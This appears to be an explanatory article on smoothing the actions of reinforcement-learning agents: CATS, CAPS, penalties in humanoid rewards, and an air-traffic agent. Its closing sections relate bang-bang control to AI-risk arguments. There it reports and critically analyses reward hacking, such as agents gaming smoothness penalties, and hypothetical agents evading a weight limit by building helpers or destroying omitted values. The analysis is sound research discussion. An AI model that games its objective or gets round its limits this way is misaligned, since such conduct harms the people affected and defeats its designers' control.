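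The proof uses the fact that the average squared distance from a set of numbers to any fixed point is their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to that point. Suppose two states are equally likely to precede s′, and the policy's action is 0.5 in s′ and 0.3 and 0.9 in the two earlier states. Then L_T is the average of 0.2² and 0.4², or 0.10. The earlier actions have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09, so the identity gives the same value, 0.09 + 0.1² = 0.10. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so L_S is 0.18, just under the bound of 0.20. Pulling the earlier actions towards the later one therefore also pulls them towards each other.

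The theorem covers states that share a next state, and nearby states don't always share one. For the parking car, the states that can lead to a given next state in one step lie on a line where almost all the variation is in velocity, so the bound gives hardly any direct protection against errors in the position reading. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that they must also assume that nearby states often have overlapping sets of next states, and they test this assumption by experiment. When they added noise to the observations, CATS changed its actions about as little as several methods with a spatial penalty, except with SAC on a simulated lunar lander.

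The method also increases the penalty gradually. At step k of K training steps, the penalty's weight is λk/K, so it starts at zero and reaches λ at the end. The agent can first learn what earns reward and then learn to do it smoothly. De Cooman and colleagues had already used a similar schedule, with no penalty for the first 60% of training and a steady increase after that. On ten benchmark tasks, the better of their two versions cut the average squared change in the action by 66% to 99%, while returns changed by at most about 3% in either direction.

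### How well CATS works

Ahn and colleagues trained each method ten times on each of five simulated tasks. The table shows some of the returns, with smoothness scores in brackets. These smoothness scores use a different scale from those of Mysore and colleagues.

| Algorithm and task | No smoothing | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 1,411 (1.464) | 1,873 (1.222) | 2,973 (0.127) |
| PPO, Walker | 3,510 (1.682) | 3,626 (0.505) | 4,071 (0.407) |
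| PPO, LunarLander | 221 (0.209) | 206 (0.214) | 227 (0.194) |
| SAC, Ant | 3,656 (2.286) | 3,482 (2.264) | 4,251 (0.557) |
| SAC, Pendulum | −149.3 (0.984) | −177.0 (0.376) | −149.0 (0.291) |

With PPO on Ant, a four-legged robot, CATS more than doubled the return and reduced the smoothness score by 91%. The average reduction over all tasks and both algorithms was 63%. On the lunar lander with PPO, the score fell by 7% and the return barely changed, and both differences are within the uncertainty.

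The gradual increase doesn't explain the result for PPO on Ant, where a constant penalty at half the final weight scored 3,024, slightly more than CATS. The schedule mattered a great deal for SAC on the same robot. CATS scored 4,251, while a constant penalty scored 3,129 at half weight and 2,572 at full weight, both less than SAC without smoothing.

CATS's developers ran these comparisons and tuned it more than most of its rivals. CATS and LipsNet++ had the same tuning budget, but CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP ran with settings from the ASAP project, which comes from the same laboratory. The laboratory's two papers also report opposite effects for ASAP with PPO on the lunar lander. It raised the return from 173 to 201 in Kwak and Hwang's tests but lowered it from 221 to 191 in those of Ahn and colleagues. The two papers used different training settings, so modest differences in return between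 smoothing methods may not hold in another set-up.

The advantage in smoothness is large enough to be more convincing, but it doesn't hold in every case. On Walker with PPO and the strongest observation noise, CAPS had a lower score than CATS (0.961 against 1.116) and nearly the same return.

Ahn and colleagues also tested the policies on a real robot arm that had to hold its hand within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. In simulation, every method succeeded on every attempt. On the real arm, plain PPO succeeded for 8% of 36 targets, CAPS for 50% and CATS for 72%. With plain PPO, the arm oscillated too much to stay near the target. In a second task, the arm only had to place a cube and let go, so steadiness mattered less. PPO succeeded in four of ten attempts, CAPS in six and CATS in five, and these differences are too small to rank the methods.

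### A smooth policy can still sit at a limit

These methods all limit how fast the action varies, either over time or between states, but not how large it is. A policy that always outputs full thrust incurs no temporal or spatial penalty, has a Lipschitz constant of zero and gets a perfect smoothness score.

Even a policy that has to switch between the action limits can spend most of its time at them. Suppose the parking car's policy has a Lipschitz constant of 10. When the car reaches the switching curve, its velocity is 1 metre per second and its acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, so its state changes at about 1.4 units per second. The action can then change by at most 14 units per second, so going from full thrust to full braking takes at least 0.14 seconds. This bound prevents an instant switch, but the car can still use full thrust or full braking for most of the 2-second trip.

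Smoothness penalties could even encourage saturation in policies that squash their output with tanh. If noise moves the network's output from 0 to 1, the squashed action changes by 0.76, but a move from 3 to 4 changes it by only 0.004. If the penalties apply to the squashed action, training can therefore reduce them by pushing the output further from zero, as long as the task tolerates the resulting actions. Shamass found a related failure in which raising the CAPS weight with a fixed entropy bonus made the policy collapse into nearly constant actions, which are smooth but useless for driving.

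In practice, smoothing often moves actions away from the limits, as it did in Mysore and colleagues' toy task and their simulated drone. Moderate actions were good enough in both, and the unsmoothed policy used large actions mainly to correct its own overshoots. A policy that keeps flipping between the limits has to leave them to become smoother, but a policy that stays at a limit for long stretches can become smoother without leaving it. The return and the smoothness score don't show whether a smoothed policy still stays at a limit this way, so one also has to measure its near-boundary occupancy.

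## Walking robots, building heating and air traffic: penalties written into the reward

CAPS and its successors smooth a policy through its training loss. Most people who train walking robots use the simpler method of subtracting penalties from the reward. They usually penalize motor torque, the change between successive actions, and how much that change itself varies from one step to the next.

### What each weight controls

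The switching function φ from the maximum principle helps to show what these costs do. Suppose that an action a adds φa to the future reward, and that the reward loses w times the square of the action and λ times the square of its change from the previous action p. Looking only at the current step, the agent maximizes

φa − wa² − λ(a − p)²

and the best action is

a = (φ + 2λp) / (2w + 2λ), clipped to the limits

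If w is zero, this becomes p + φ/(2λ). As long as φ keeps its value, the action moves by φ/(2λ) at every step until it reaches a limit. The penalty on changes slows the action's approach to the limit but doesn't prevent it. With φ = 0.2, going from −1 to +1 takes two steps if λ = 0.1 and 20 steps if λ = 1.

If w is positive, the action settles at φ/(2w), where a equals p, regardless of λ. The penalty on size therefore determines where the action settles, while the penalty on changes determines how fast it gets there. An agent that looks further ahead also accounts for the penalty for changing back, so it may not move toward a limit it would soon have to leave.

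### A humanoid's reward

*Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical reward for a small humanoid that has to walk at a commanded speed. The reward at each step is the sum of these terms, multiplied by their weights:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | 2.0 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 1.0 |
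| Foot clearance | 1.0 |
| Rhythm of the gait | 0.75 |
| Change in the action since the last step | −0.15 |
| Size of the action | −0.125 |
| Distance of the joints from their default angles | −0.125 |
| Joint torque | −0.002 |
| Joint velocity | −0.002 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.000025 |
| Rocking of the body | −2.0 |
| Tilt of the body | −5.0 |
| Tilt of the feet | −5.0 |
| Slipping of the feet | −2.0 |
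| Joints at their position limits | −10.0 |
| Contact by an arm, the body or the head | −10.0 |

The weights look very unequal partly because the terms have different units. If torque is in newton-metres, a total of 100 lowers the reward by 0.2 points, while changing the action by 1 lowers it by 0.15.

This reward penalizes the absolute change in the action. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains robots to imitate recorded motions and penalizes the squared change instead, with a weight of −0.1 and no other smoothness term. As in the parking problem, the squared penalty discourages sudden jumps more than the absolute one.

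Penalties with the same name can measure different things. "Action rate" means the size of the action in the small humanoid's reward, but the squared change in the action in the motion-imitating humanoid's. In *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which describes a humanoid with extra limbs, it means the squared change in the action's rate of change, with a weight of −3. *CLOT* (2026) has both an "action rate" penalty of −0.1 and an "action smoothness" penalty of −0.2.

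Some rewards also penalize saturation itself. *HLO-AMP* (2026), on humanoids that carry and move objects, subtracts a penalty with weight 1 for saturated joint torques and another with weight 10 for commands that exceed their limits before clipping. The second penalty is useful because clipping otherwise removes information about how far the policy's output is outside the range.

Rewards for walking robots may not need long lists of terms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but they used fewer than ten. Only one of these, a penalty on changes in the action, was aimed at smooth control. Two types of humanoid learned to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and the policies also worked on real robots. Seo and colleagues didn't remove the terms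 one at a time, so the result doesn't show which ones the robots need.

### A large action can mean a small torque

In most of these robots, the action is a target angle for each joint. A spring-like controller, called a *PD controller*, turns the target into a torque:

torque = K_p(q₀ + a − q) − K_d × dq/dt

Here q is the joint's current angle, q₀ its default angle and a the action. K_p is the stiffness of the spring, and K_d is a damping factor that resists motion. With a stiffness of 60, a joint at rest half a radian from its target gets 30 newton-metres of torque. Once it reaches the target and stops, it gets none, however large a is. An action of zero still produces 30 newton-metres if something has pushed the joint half a radian from its default angle.

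A penalty on the size of the action therefore pulls the robot towards its default posture, and does not reliably save effort. Saving effort requires a penalty on torque. *Humanoid SRL* applies one by dividing each joint's torque by its limit, squaring the result and giving it a weight of −0.25. If all 24 joints ran at full torque, the penalty would be 6 points per step, equal to the maximum combined reward for tracking the target joint angles and turning rate.

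The action can also saturate when the motor could still produce much more torque. Seo and colleagues set each joint's action range to the distance between its default angle and its position limit. Suppose a joint stands at its default angle, 0.3 radians from its limit, and has a stiffness of 25. The largest action then produces only 7.5 newton-metres, even if the motor could deliver more. They recommend removing the action limits if a robot fails to generate enough torque for this reason.

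Stiffness also affects learning. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained two simulated humanoids with a stiffness of 60, and both learned to walk from about 13 minutes of experience. With the softer default settings, one needed 22 minutes and the other 66. Bohlinger and Peters explain that stiff joints follow their targets closely, which makes the effect of each action more predictable. But stiff joints also pass on more jitter. A flicker of 0.1 radians in the target changes the torque by 6 newton-metres at a stiffness of 60 and by 2.5 at 25. This may be one reason their reward still penalizes fast changes in the action.

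### Replacing the penalties with a limit on sensitivity

Tuning these weights for every new robot takes work. *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the smoothness terms in the reward with a single term in the training objective. The researchers attribute the jitter to simulators whose motors can produce any torque at any moment, which lets policies learn something close to bang-bang control that real motors can't reproduce.

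They noticed that policies trained with smoothness rewards were also less sensitive to their inputs, so they penalized the sensitivity directly. Their method, Lipschitz-Constrained Policies (LCP), maximizes

expected return − λ × the average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

where π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s, and ∇ₛ is the gradient with respect to the state. For a Gaussian policy with one action and a fixed standard deviation σ, the average works out as the squared slope of the mean action divided by σ². A slope of 2 with σ = 0.5 gives a penalty of 16. Halving the slope reduces it to 4, but so does doubling σ, so a policy can also lower this penalty by acting more randomly.

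The table gives results from simulation, averaged over three training runs. Jitter is based on the third derivative of the action.

| Method | Jitter | Energy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 42.7 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.8 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.9 | 26.56 |
| LCP | 3.21 | 24.6 | 26.03 |

Smoothness rewards reduced jitter by 86% and the return by 8%, while LCP reduced them by 92% and 10%. The difference in return is well within the variation across training runs, so LCP's main advantage is that it has only one weight to tune. But at five times the chosen weight, the jitter almost vanished, the return fell to 16.11, and the joints moved at about a quarter of their former speed.

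Four real humanoid robots walked using LCP policies trained with the same penalty weight. The published measurements on real robots include no other smoothing method, so they show that LCP works on real robots but not whether it works better than smoothness rewards.

*DAMP* (2026) uses the same gradient penalty to train a humanoid with PPO. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) instead limit the policy's sensitivity through the network's weights. This avoids the extra memory that the gradient penalty needs, and they report comparable performance.

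*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) relates the limit on a policy's sensitivity to joint stiffness. If a joint has a stiffness of 60 newton-metres per radian and is pushed 0.1 radians out of place, it resists with 6 newton-metres. If the policy also moves the target 0.1 radians the other way, the resistance doubles to 12. The policy's sensitivity therefore adds to the joint's stiffness. The paper starts from the greatest stiffness the task allows and derives a limit on sensitivity that can differ between directions. It reports steadier walking with less oscillation and energy use.

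### Limits in place of weights

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) more recently compared several methods on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, with less favourable results for LCP. The return in this table measures only how well the robot followed its commanded velocity.

| Method | Action change, arms (rad/s) | Action change, legs and waist (rad/s) | Return |
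|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes | 4.57 | 11.99 | 39.0 |
| Penalty on changes and on changes of changes | 1.72 | 5.92 | 36.0 |
| LCP | 1.76 | 8.75 | 30.7 |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 5.02 | 35.0 |

Adding the second penalty more than halved the changes in the action and lowered the return by 8%. LCP was no smoother than the two penalties together, and its return was 15% lower. Panchal and colleagues weren't promoting either method, but they don't report how much they tuned each one.

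The DeCap method sets limits in physical units. For example, it allows arm joints an acceleration of 20 radians per second squared and leg joints 600, because it is mainly the legs that have to react to the ground. When a joint exceeds 70% of a limit during training, the episode may end, and the robot then loses its future rewards. For the arms, the chance of this is 37.5% per step at 85% of the limit and 50% at the limit.

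Panchal and colleagues argue that fixed penalty weights fail on new terrain because, on difficult ground, the reward for following the commanded velocity can outweigh a penalty that was large enough on flat ground. On the real robot, DeCap cut the average change in the arms' actions by 60% compared with the two penalties, but the average change in the legs' actions was almost the same (1.03 against 1.04). On gravel, the torso's average rotation was only slightly lower with DeCap, and the measurements varied widely.

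The comparison changes two things at once, because DeCap also treats arms and legs separately, while the penalties weight every joint equally. Heavier penalties on the arms might have produced much of the same improvement, but nobody tested that. DeCap also needs tuning, since training collapsed when the chance of ending an episode began at 50% of a limit instead of 70%.

### Higher-order penalties and building heating

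Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three penalties on the squared differences between recent actions:

- first order: a_t − a_{t−1}
- second order: a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}
- third order: a_t − 3a_{t−1} + 3a_{t−2} − a_{t−3}

An action that rises by 0.1 at every step incurs only the first-order penalty. One that follows a parabola also incurs the second-order penalty but not the third-order one. Each penalty had a weight of 0.1, and PPO trained five agents per setting on each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average returns, with the standard deviation of the action's third difference in brackets.

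| Task | No penalty | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,052 (6.81) | 990 (2.81) | 937 (1.73) | 725 (1.44) |
| Hopper | 1,977 (8.01) | 1,711 (2.57) | 1,577 (2.83) | 1,379 (1.82) |
| Reacher | −6 (0.158) | −4 (0.144) | −5 (0.143) | −5 (0.097) |
| LunarLander | 204 (2.52) | 102 (2.22) | 185 (1.50) | 230 (1.05) |

The third-order penalty gave the smoothest actions on every task. It also reduced the return by 31% on HalfCheetah and 30% on Hopper, more than the "modest performance cost" Ahmed and colleagues describe. Hopper's returns varied so much between runs that its loss is uncertain, as is the gain on the lunar lander. Ahmed and colleagues don't state whether the returns include the penalties. If the returns do include them, part of the loss is the penalty itself.

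They gave the penalties equal weights to make the comparison fair, but that doesn't make them equally strong. If an action alternates between −1 and +1 at every step, the first-, second- and third-order differences are 2, 4 and 8 in size, and their squares are 4, 16 and 64. At a weight of 0.1, the first-order penalty is 0.4 points per step and the third-order penalty is 6.4. The third-order agents may be smoother simply because their penalty was larger. The smoothness measure also favours them, because it measures the quantity their penalty reduces. On HalfCheetah, the first-order penalty had already removed 59% of the roughness while reducing the return by 6%.

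Ahmed and colleagues then applied the penalties to a simulated building with two heating and cooling zones, using a model fitted to data from a real building. The agent sets target temperatures and air dampers, and its reward combines energy use and comfort. Smooth control reduced the number of times the equipment switched by 60%.

Switching heating equipment less often should reduce wear, since the equipment survives a limited number of switches. It should also save energy, because starting the equipment takes more power than running it steadily. But Ahmed and colleagues give no figures for the energy saved or the return lost in the building. They describe the return as competitive and base their case for energy savings on earlier work about frequent switching.

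### An air-traffic agent that gave too many instructions

Every instruction from an air traffic controller takes up radio time and a pilot's attention. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO agent to guide two simulated aircraft along their routes. Every six seconds, the agent could turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing.

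With a reward for staying near the route and no penalty for giving instructions, the agent gave an average of 113 instructions per half-hour episode. Many alternated between left and right as it tried to keep the aircraft exactly on the centreline.

Carvell and colleagues then added a penalty that depends on the number of steps n since the last instruction:

penalty = 0.25 × (1 − n/10) for n below 10, and zero after that

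The mean fell 87%, to 14.5 instructions, and the agent now gave them mainly where the route turned. The penalty alone doesn't explain the drop, because the new agent could also earn a bonus, unavailable to the first agent, for giving fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft.

The penalty also changed when the agent gave instructions. A single turn subtracts 0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1) = 1.375 points over the following minute. Seven turns a minute apart therefore subtract 9.6 points, but seven in a row subtract only 2.9, because each new instruction restarts the penalty before the previous one has run its course. The agent learned to turn in bursts, with no instructions between them, much as the car that minimizes fuel uses full thrust and then coasts.

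A human controller would give such a burst as one instruction. Carvell and colleagues added a program that queries the policy repeatedly before time advances and combines the resulting actions. For example, seven right turns of 10 degrees become "turn right 70 degrees". This halved the mean number of instructions to 7.2. An agent trained to choose among 37 actions, including turns of up to 90 degrees, averaged 6.3, but the difference is not statistically significant.

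### Finding a weight that works

When the aircraft also had to avoid each other, the agent gave a mean of 81.2 instructions, even after the program had combined them. The penalty's weight rose only from 0.25 to 0.3, while the new reward for keeping the aircraft apart had a weight of 2. The task was also harder, so some of the extra instructions were probably necessary. Still, a penalty has little effect if the agent can get more reward by incurring it, and a weight that suits one task can be too small for another.

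A penalty that is too large can make doing nothing the best policy. The small humanoid's reward for matching its commanded speed is 2e^(−error). If the command is 0.5 metres per second and the robot stands still, it still gets 1.21 of the 2 points. Walking at the right speed adds 0.79, plus any gains from other reward terms. If the penalties for walking exceed that total, the robot does better by standing still.

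Bohlinger and Peters designed their reward so that a robot standing still earns zero from the main term and only about 2% of the maximum from a second term, which rewards holding the commanded speed.

If penalties exceed the reward for walking, the agent may even do best by ending the episode early. Suppose each step earns 1 point and incurs 1.5 points in penalties. A robot that walks for 1,000 steps ends with −500 points, while one that falls at once loses only the penalty for falling, which is 10 points in the small humanoid's reward. Many rewards therefore include a bonus for every step the robot stays up, which is 5 points in *HLO-AMP*.

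Seo and colleagues reduce the risk by increasing the penalties as the robot stays up longer, so it can learn to walk before it has to walk smoothly. Ahn and colleagues apply the same idea to their penalty in the training loss, but its weight follows a fixed schedule.

Sparse rewards make the balance harder to strike, as in the 2021 experiments where Gaussian agents saved effort and never found the task's reward. In *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) subtracted 0.05 points whenever a simulated car, choosing among a few discrete manoeuvres, changed its action. The penalty reduced oscillation on a two-way road but was counterproductive at an intersection, where rewards were sparse.

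They suspect that the penalty trapped the agents in a poor solution. That would explain a low return better than it explains the increase in oscillation, because the simplest way to avoid the penalty is to repeat one action forever. Ahn and colleagues cite this and two other studies as evidence that reward penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse, but the mechanism remains unclear.

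### Reward penalty or training-loss penalty

A reward penalty changes the problem, so even a perfect learner would end up with a different policy. Chen, Tang and colleagues object to reward penalties for this reason. A penalty in the training loss leaves the problem and its best policy unchanged but pulls the trained policy away from that best policy. Both kinds of penalty can reduce performance; robots trained with too much LCP, for example, were sluggish.

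If the reward penalizes changes in action, the agent also has to remember its previous action, p. In the formula at the start of this section, the best action depends on p. With φ = 0.2, λ = 1 and w = 0, it is −0.9 if p is −1 and 0.1 if p is 0, even when the robot's position and velocity are the same. Without p as an input, the policy can't distinguish these cases and the critic can't predict the penalty.

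Designers therefore add the missing information to the observations. Ahmed and colleagues add the last three actions, which are needed to calculate the third-order penalty. Carvell and colleagues add the time since the last instruction, up to one minute, when their penalty ends. A temporal penalty in the training loss does not require this extra information, because it compares the policy's outputs in two recorded states.

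Reward penalties also make returns harder to compare, because a smoother agent can have a higher penalized return while doing the task worse. Chen, Tang and colleagues trained with their penalty but left it out when they tested the agents.

The better kind of penalty depends on why smoothness matters. Instructing a pilot and starting a heating system both have real drawbacks, so the reward should penalize them. The agent can then plan ahead to avoid the penalties, for example by choosing a route that needs fewer turns. If the jitter is only a by-product of training, there is less reason to change the reward.

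## What bang-bang control does and does not show about strong optimizers

The team at TU Delft rewarded its racing drones for progress through the gates and left motor temperature out of the reward. The networks learned to switch the motors so violently that the motors overheated. Some people who worry about advanced AI expect a capable system to cause the same problem on a larger scale, by pursuing its stated goal and ruining something its designers cared about but never mentioned. The mathematics of bang-bang control proves a narrower claim, though it can look like a proof of that worry.

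### Edge instantiation and Russell's remark

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* (2016) that for most goals we might try to formalize or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at "an extreme edge of the solution space" and looks to us like a very strange example of what we asked for, or not an example at all. Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, and Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The goal did not specify a size, so the system would get the most smiles by making each one as small as possible.

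In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent that has to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. One remedy is to give a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. But the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. If a rule forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other agents to do the moving.

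Having the agent accept any plan that scores above some threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because flooding the room also passes, and some other step in the agent's reasoning may rank it above the modest plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the problem is hard to fix with simple patches, but not that it is unsolvable. He assumes that human values are too complex to write down in full, and that a system won't try to do what we meant unless someone builds it to.

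Stuart Russell (2014) makes a related point in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If we care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) quotes this remark along with the two concerns that precede it, neither of which requires consciousness or malice: the objective may not match human values, and a capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help with almost any task.

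Russell's qualification "often" is important. It also appears in the slides of his talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, which apply the point to human values left out of the objective. Yudkowsky uses Russell's observation to explain why strange solutions arise systematically. If the instructions were merely ambiguous, we would expect a random interpretation, but maximizing favours extreme ones.

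### The argument from control theory

Seyde and colleagues derive the bang-bang rule without mentioning AI risk, so anyone who wants to connect the two has to supply the steps. The control part of the argument has four premises:

1. The action has a lower and an upper limit.
2. The action enters the dynamics linearly.
3. The objective doesn't charge for using the action.
4. The optimizer is good enough to find the optimum.

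If the first three premises hold, the optimal action is at a limit whenever the switching function is nonzero. If the fourth also holds, the agent takes that action. In Russell's terms, the action is a variable missing from the objective, and the optimizer sets it to an extreme value.

In bang-bang control, the action is missing from the objective, but it goes to a limit because it affects something in the objective. The car's paint colour is also missing from the objective, but it doesn't affect the travel time, so nothing pushes it towards an extreme.

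Without limits on the action, there may be no optimum. If the parking car can use a force of up to F, its 1-metre trip takes 2/√F seconds and uses 2F^1.5 units of energy. Raising F from 1 to 100 makes the trip ten times as fast and multiplies the energy by a thousand. With no limit on F, there is always a faster plan that uses more energy, so removing the first premise strengthens the worry.

When an action's effect isn't linear, the best action can be moderate. Suppose the car's wheels spin if the driver presses too hard, so that a pedal position a between 0 and 1 produces an acceleration of a − 0.75a². The acceleration is greatest at a = 2/3, so the driver starts fastest by pressing the pedal two thirds of the way.

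If the objective penalizes the action, the optimal action depends on the penalty's shape and weight. A squared penalty usually gives intermediate actions, but with an absolute-value penalty, full thrust is still optimal for part of the trip. Even when all four premises hold, a moderate action can be optimal along a singular arc, as with the raft whose crew shouldn't row.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the fourth premise never strictly holds for a trained model. The network may be unable to represent the best policy, its training covers only a sample of the situations it will meet, and the training algorithm finds only an approximate solution. They see these errors as one more way for a system to depart from what its developers intended. They call for a limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI because nobody can tell in advance at what point further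 optimization becomes harmful.

In the robot experiments, imperfect optimization led some agents to saturate their actions too little and others too much. The ordinary SAC agent did not use the limits enough when it parked its car, while the agents that followed a target along a line jumped back and forth when a moderate action was best. Among the 80-muscle walkers with different entropy settings, the one with the most saturated actions earned the lowest return. A high share of saturated actions is therefore weak evidence that an agent is a strong optimizer.

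### Wear, heat and energy

The best evidence linking bang-bang control to strong optimizers is how freely agents used whatever their reward left out. Seyde and colleagues point out that energy and maintenance affect the choice of controller on real robots but not in the standard benchmarks. Their simulated walker, whose reward didn't penalize effort, mostly used actions near the limits. A gentler gait could earn nearly as much, so much of the walker's effort added almost no reward.

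The parking car shows how this can happen even with a perfect optimizer. When energy has a small weight in the objective, the car arrives 0.6% later and uses 12% less energy, a trade most drivers would accept. If the objective omits energy, the optimizer rejects that trade, and would reject any energy saving, however large, that delayed the car by a microsecond.

The racing drones had the same problem in real hardware, although their designers presumably knew that motors can overheat. Neuroflight, the other drone with overheating motors, is weaker evidence. Its reward already encouraged smooth control, so its jitter wasn't simply due to something missing from the reward.

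The training method also causes some of the saturation, so saturated actions are weaker evidence about the objective. The usual entropy bonus, which is unrelated to walking, pushed the muscle commands to their limits, and the agent walked worse. This fits Yudkowsky's point that any stage of a system can favour extremes.

None of this damage was severe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its objective, are benign, and that designers can usually correct the objective. They study a harder case, in which the objective stays fixed and scores only outcomes in a complex world. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent then causes a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe, as when a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls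 over.

In their model, the danger comes from competence. The overheated motors are poor evidence for that kind of danger, because a network that switched randomly between the limits could overheat them too.

Yudkowsky expects early versions of the problem to look mild and easy to patch, which would give developers false confidence. If he is right, the ease with which TU Delft fixed its motors is not reassuring. It isn't evidence of danger either, since the fix would have been just as easy if the problem never got worse.

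### Extreme actions with gentle outcomes

The least-time car uses full thrust and full braking, the most extreme actions available to it, and stops exactly where the driver wanted. Edge instantiation refers to solutions that fail to achieve what the goal was meant to achieve, so saturated actions alone are not an example of it.

However, the car stops gently only because the problem requires it to arrive at zero velocity. If it only has to reach the spot, the fastest plan is full thrust all the way. The trip takes 1.41 seconds instead of 2, and the car crosses the spot at 1.41 metres per second, the highest speed it can reach in one metre from rest. With arrival speed missing from the objective, the optimizer sets it to an extreme value, as Russell's remark suggests.

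The harm in this example comes from the missing requirement, since the thrust was at its limit in the safe version too. An agent can also reach an extreme outcome through ordinary actions, for example by flooding a workplace with 4,000 normal-sized buckets of water. How often an agent's actions saturate therefore doesn't show whether its goal leaves out something important.

### Limits that people chose

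Another objection is that people set the limits. If engineers cap thrust at what the machine can safely use, an extreme action is just the largest one they permitted.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which limits do protect us. Suppose we value two things, x and y, equally. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. An optimizer that maximizes only x drives y to zero and x to about 4.25. If x and y both started at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, and Neth comments that "the lower bound rescues us". But if both started at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25.

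The same limits can therefore leave us better or worse off, depending on how good our current state is. Neth accounts for this in the case against such objectives by assuming that at least one omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that any state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

The limits on the robots' commands did not always protect them. The 38-gram drone's default thrust limit left its motors room to correct its tilt, as its designers intended. But surely nobody chose the enormous action range of Raffin's four-legged robot for safety. The TU Delft motors could run at minimum or maximum power but could not withstand rapid switching between the two, which a limit on the size of a command doesn't prevent.

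Limits work as a safeguard if their designers have anticipated how the system might fail. That is realistic for a motor, but much less so for a system that can find plans its designers never considered, like the agent that gets around the 50-kilogram rule by building helpers.

### What counts as the action

The same behaviour can also look moderate or extreme depending on which variable we call the action. Under a strict jerk limit, the car's acceleration stays moderate while its jerk is always at a limit. The driver with the spinning wheels presses the pedal only two thirds of the way, but the tyres deliver their maximum force to the road. In a walking robot, a target angle at its limit may produce very little torque.

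The motor gets equally hot whichever variable we label the action, so an argument about risk should concern heat, arrival speed and other outcomes people care about. The sign rule applies only to actions, so bang-bang theory does not directly support an argument about those outcomes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem that is more relevant to strong optimizers than bang-bang control is, and it doesn't require linearity. They describe the world by several attributes that people want more of and that compete for the same resources. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes. If the optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because otherwise the agent could raise its score by shifting resources from an omitted attribute to an included one. They add that this state "may not even be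 suboptimal", so showing harm requires further conditions.

The proof assumes that this exchange is always possible, which is not true of the car. Once the car is using full thrust in the right direction, burning extra fuel can't get it to the spot any sooner. It uses 2 units of fuel, the most it can use in 2 seconds, and leaves the rest in the tank. An optimizer uses up an omitted resource only as long as doing so improves its score, so it may stop well short of the worst case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that every imperfect measure becomes harmful under stronger optimization. Whether one does depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

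### Smoothness penalties as a model for alignment

Designers can use smoothness penalties to make an agent give up extreme behaviour, often with little loss of task performance. With CAPS, the designers knew that rapid changes in the motor commands were causing the trouble on the Boston University drone, and they could measure those changes at every step.

A penalty on switching can reduce motor heat without anyone measuring the heat, because heat rises with switching. The penalty also reduces any other harm that switching causes, including harms nobody has thought of. But it doesn't reduce harms that have other causes. For example, a motor that stays at full power incurs no smoothness penalty, however hot it gets. Smoothing can also make something else worse, as it did for the simulated cars that steered more smoothly with ZAPS-DA but crashed more often.

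Agents can also find ways to do what a penalty discourages while being penalized less. The drone network M16 could avoid its penalty by splitting a jump in motor power into two steps, and the air-traffic agent learned to give its instructions in bursts. Both cases are harmless, but they resemble Yudkowsky's 50-kilogram rule, where blocking one extreme plan leads the agent to the next one.

An objective can include every relevant term and still fail if the weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) shows this with a hypothetical agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the agent gives too much weight to the number of meals, its best plan can be to serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

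Robot designers have the same problem with their penalties, but they can try another weight and retrain. That may not be possible for a powerful system already in use. Cross and colleagues prove that such catastrophic objectives exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one.

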